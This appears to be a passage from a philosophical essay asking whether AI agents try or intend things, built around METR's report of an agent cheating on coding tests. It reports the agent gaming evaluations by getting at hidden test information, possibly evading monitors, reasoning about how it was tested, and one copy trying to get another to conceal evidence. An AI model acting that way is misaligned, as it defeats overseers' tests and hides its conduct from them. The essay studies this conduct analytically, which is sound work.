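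*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods of reading beliefs or intentions off a model's internal states are too fragile, and that researchers should base their interpretations on behaviour. It discusses four conditions for counting internal states as beliefs: they should usually be true where we would expect the system to be right, fit together, occur across different topics, and help to produce what the system does. The last two conditions support the paper's argument, because nobody could check them by examining one state in one situation.

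But this is no reason to ignore what happens inside the model. METR says that testing a model from outside before its release can't rule out that it is just getting better at evading its monitors. Ruling that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR did see the model's reasoning text, which can help cause the cheating, unlike an explanation given afterwards. But a model's account of itself can be wrong, as the addition example showed. The text could also become less informative if developers penalised a model for writing about forbidden plans, since the model might learn only to stop writing about them. OpenAI says it avoids such training, and METR counts this in its favour.

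### What would change if the result were guaranteed

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a formal definition of intention. It starts from a simple thought. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer bother, so their growth is what she intends. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, provided that the other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome:

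U(a) ≤ U(a′, with Y guaranteed)

Here a is the agent's action, a′ is an alternative action, Y is the outcome or set of outcomes that a brings about, and U is how good the result is from the agent's point of view, averaged over what might happen. Y must also contain nothing unnecessary. If guaranteeing only part of Y would have been enough, the rest was a side effect.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £50,000, the garage is worth £20,000 to Bob, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage then leaves him £30,000 better off. The table shows how well he would do if he left the garage alone.

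| What we guarantee | Bob's gain without a fire | At least £30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | No |
| The car is destroyed | £0 | No |
| He gets the insurance money | £50,000 | Yes |
| Both | £50,000 | Yes, but the money alone was enough |

Bob therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it. The definition also covers means to an end. If a robot has to operate an espresso machine to fetch coffee, it intends to operate the machine, because it would skip that step if the step were already done.

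We usually don't know how good an outcome is for a machine, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. The researchers told GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend the user to say "apple".

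We could do the same with an agent that cheats by telling it, truthfully, that it will get full marks whatever it hands in. If it then hands in an unfinished program, it was working for the marks. If it finishes the program properly, it also wanted a program that works. Finding out about the hidden tests would count as an intended means if the agent stopped looking for them once it had what it needed.

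In a case described by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but it may not have recognised at first what the instructions were for, or the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an agent that its marks are safe could have similar side effects. The agent might also not believe it, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about how it was being tested.

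The behavioural version also applies to very simple systems, as Ward and colleagues recognise. If you guarantee that a room will stay at 21 degrees, the thermostat stops heating it, so by this version the thermostat intended the room to be at 21 degrees. They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original one if the system always does what is best for it, whatever changes in its surroundings, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They say it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

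Even a perfect test for intention might not be a test for trying. The reluctant chess player tries to win so that her friend won't catch her holding back. If we guaranteed that he wouldn't catch her, she could play carelessly and be just as happy, but guaranteeing her a win would only make things worse. So by Ward's definition, she intends not to be caught and doesn't intend to win. This fits Holguín and Lederman's view that people can try to do something without intending to. Ludwig would say the definition misses one of her intentions.

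### Agents, tools and figures of speech

Sceptics doubt that any of these methods finds real aims. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people readily see intentions where there are none. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched moving triangles and circles described a chase and an escape. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, thought it understood them. Freire and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that language models have intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. They suggest calling an AI agent an *agentic tool*, which can pursue goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits.

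The examples show that quick impressions of intention are unreliable. But METR's agent did more than look purposeful, because it obtained information that helped it pass. An "agentic tool" can also pursue goals, which may be all that trying in the permissive sense requires. That description fits the cheating less well, since nobody gave the agent the objective of getting round the rules.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the more radical argument that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Even if this is right, an agent might lack the intentions needed to mean something and still be trying to pass a test, just as the bear was trying to eat the smartphone without meaning anything by it.

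The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a position in between. According to List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he thinks current AI systems show a new form of agency without anything like human intelligence. On such a view, we could describe the cheating as agency without supposing that the agent understood the rules it broke.

List himself defends a stronger view. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can often predict a system best by treating it as having beliefs and goals, as when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. For Dennett, any system we can usefully predict this way is by definition an intentional system. List treats the success of such explanations only as *evidence* of agency, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. On his view, an explanation in terms of goals could therefore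 work well and still be wrong.

A sceptic may reply that an AI system is just carrying out calculations. List answers that describing the calculations doesn't rule out a description in terms of goals, any more than describing your nerve cells rules out that you went to the polling station to vote. This is a good answer to the claim that mechanisms can't have aims, but it doesn't show that a particular mechanism has them. For that, List asks whether the aim makes a difference. It does if the agent would not have cheated without the aim, and would still have cheated with it in similar circumstances. METR's results leave the second condition uncertain, because METR believes that a task's exact wording can affect how often models cheat. If a trivial change of wording stopped the cheating, the wording might explain the cheating better than any settled aim.

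Dung measures agency along five dimensions, so he would not expect a simple answer to whether the system is an agent. The dimensions are pursuing goals, acting without being prompted, affecting the world without someone else's help, planning ahead and acting for reasons. METR's agent does well on affecting the world without help and on planning ahead, since it runs its own commands and works on long tasks. It does less well on acting without being prompted, because it starts only when someone gives it a task. Acting for reasons is the hardest dimension to assess. It requires beliefs that combine flexibly with each other and with different motives, and perhaps reflection on one's reasons.

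This approach explains why people disagree about such systems without assuming that one side is simply wrong. It leaves open how much of each dimension trying requires. Even bacteria pursue goals in Dung's minimal sense, because they reliably avoid harmful substances. He ascribes these goals to them simply because doing so helps us predict what they do.

### The model, the character or the whole system

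If something was trying to pass METR's tests, it might have been the model, a character the model was playing, or the whole system METR ran.

The idea of a character comes from how developers train language models. *The persona selection model* explains that a model first learns to predict how all sorts of texts continue, including stories and conversations. To do this well, it has to work out what a particular speaker would say next. Developers then train it further to write mostly as one speaker, a helpful assistant. Dung thinks the best goal to ascribe to a model after the first stage is predicting text accurately. If so, the assistant may have aims, such as finishing a program, that the model doesn't share.

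According to Freire and colleagues, Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest that we understand a model's side of a conversation as role-play. An actor who plays a thief isn't trying to steal, but one who really took wallets from the audience would be stealing, whatever part he was playing, and METR's agent really did get at the hidden information. An actor also has aims that the thief he plays doesn't share, such as earning applause and wages. If the model has no further aim that explains the cheating, the character's aim guided it. Calling it role-play then changes whose aim we think it was, but gives us no reason to deny that there was one.

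List makes a related point about free will. He thinks that if an AI system has free will, it belongs to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person makes choices and her brain does not. He was distinguishing the system from its hardware, but the point also bears on METR's agent. The agent's model only produces text, and without the program around it, it couldn't open a file, let alone work on a task for hours.

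A model may differ from a forgetful person who relies on a notebook. She is still the one who tries, and she has aims even when she has left the notebook at home. A model that isn't running has only weights, which give it dispositions to behave in various ways. In a long task, its aim of passing this particular test may depend on the text that the program keeps supplying.

The attempts to make another copy conceal evidence also suggest that what tries is a particular run of the system, rather than the model considered as a set of weights. Both copies had the same weights and would normally play the same character, yet one was trying to get the other to do something the other might have refused to do. We would similarly distinguish two people who had the same upbringing. The shared weights explain why many separate runs cheat in similar ways. So when METR speaks of a model's propensity to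 cheat, or someone asks whether a model is aligned in Christiano's sense, the question is what its runs tend to try to do.
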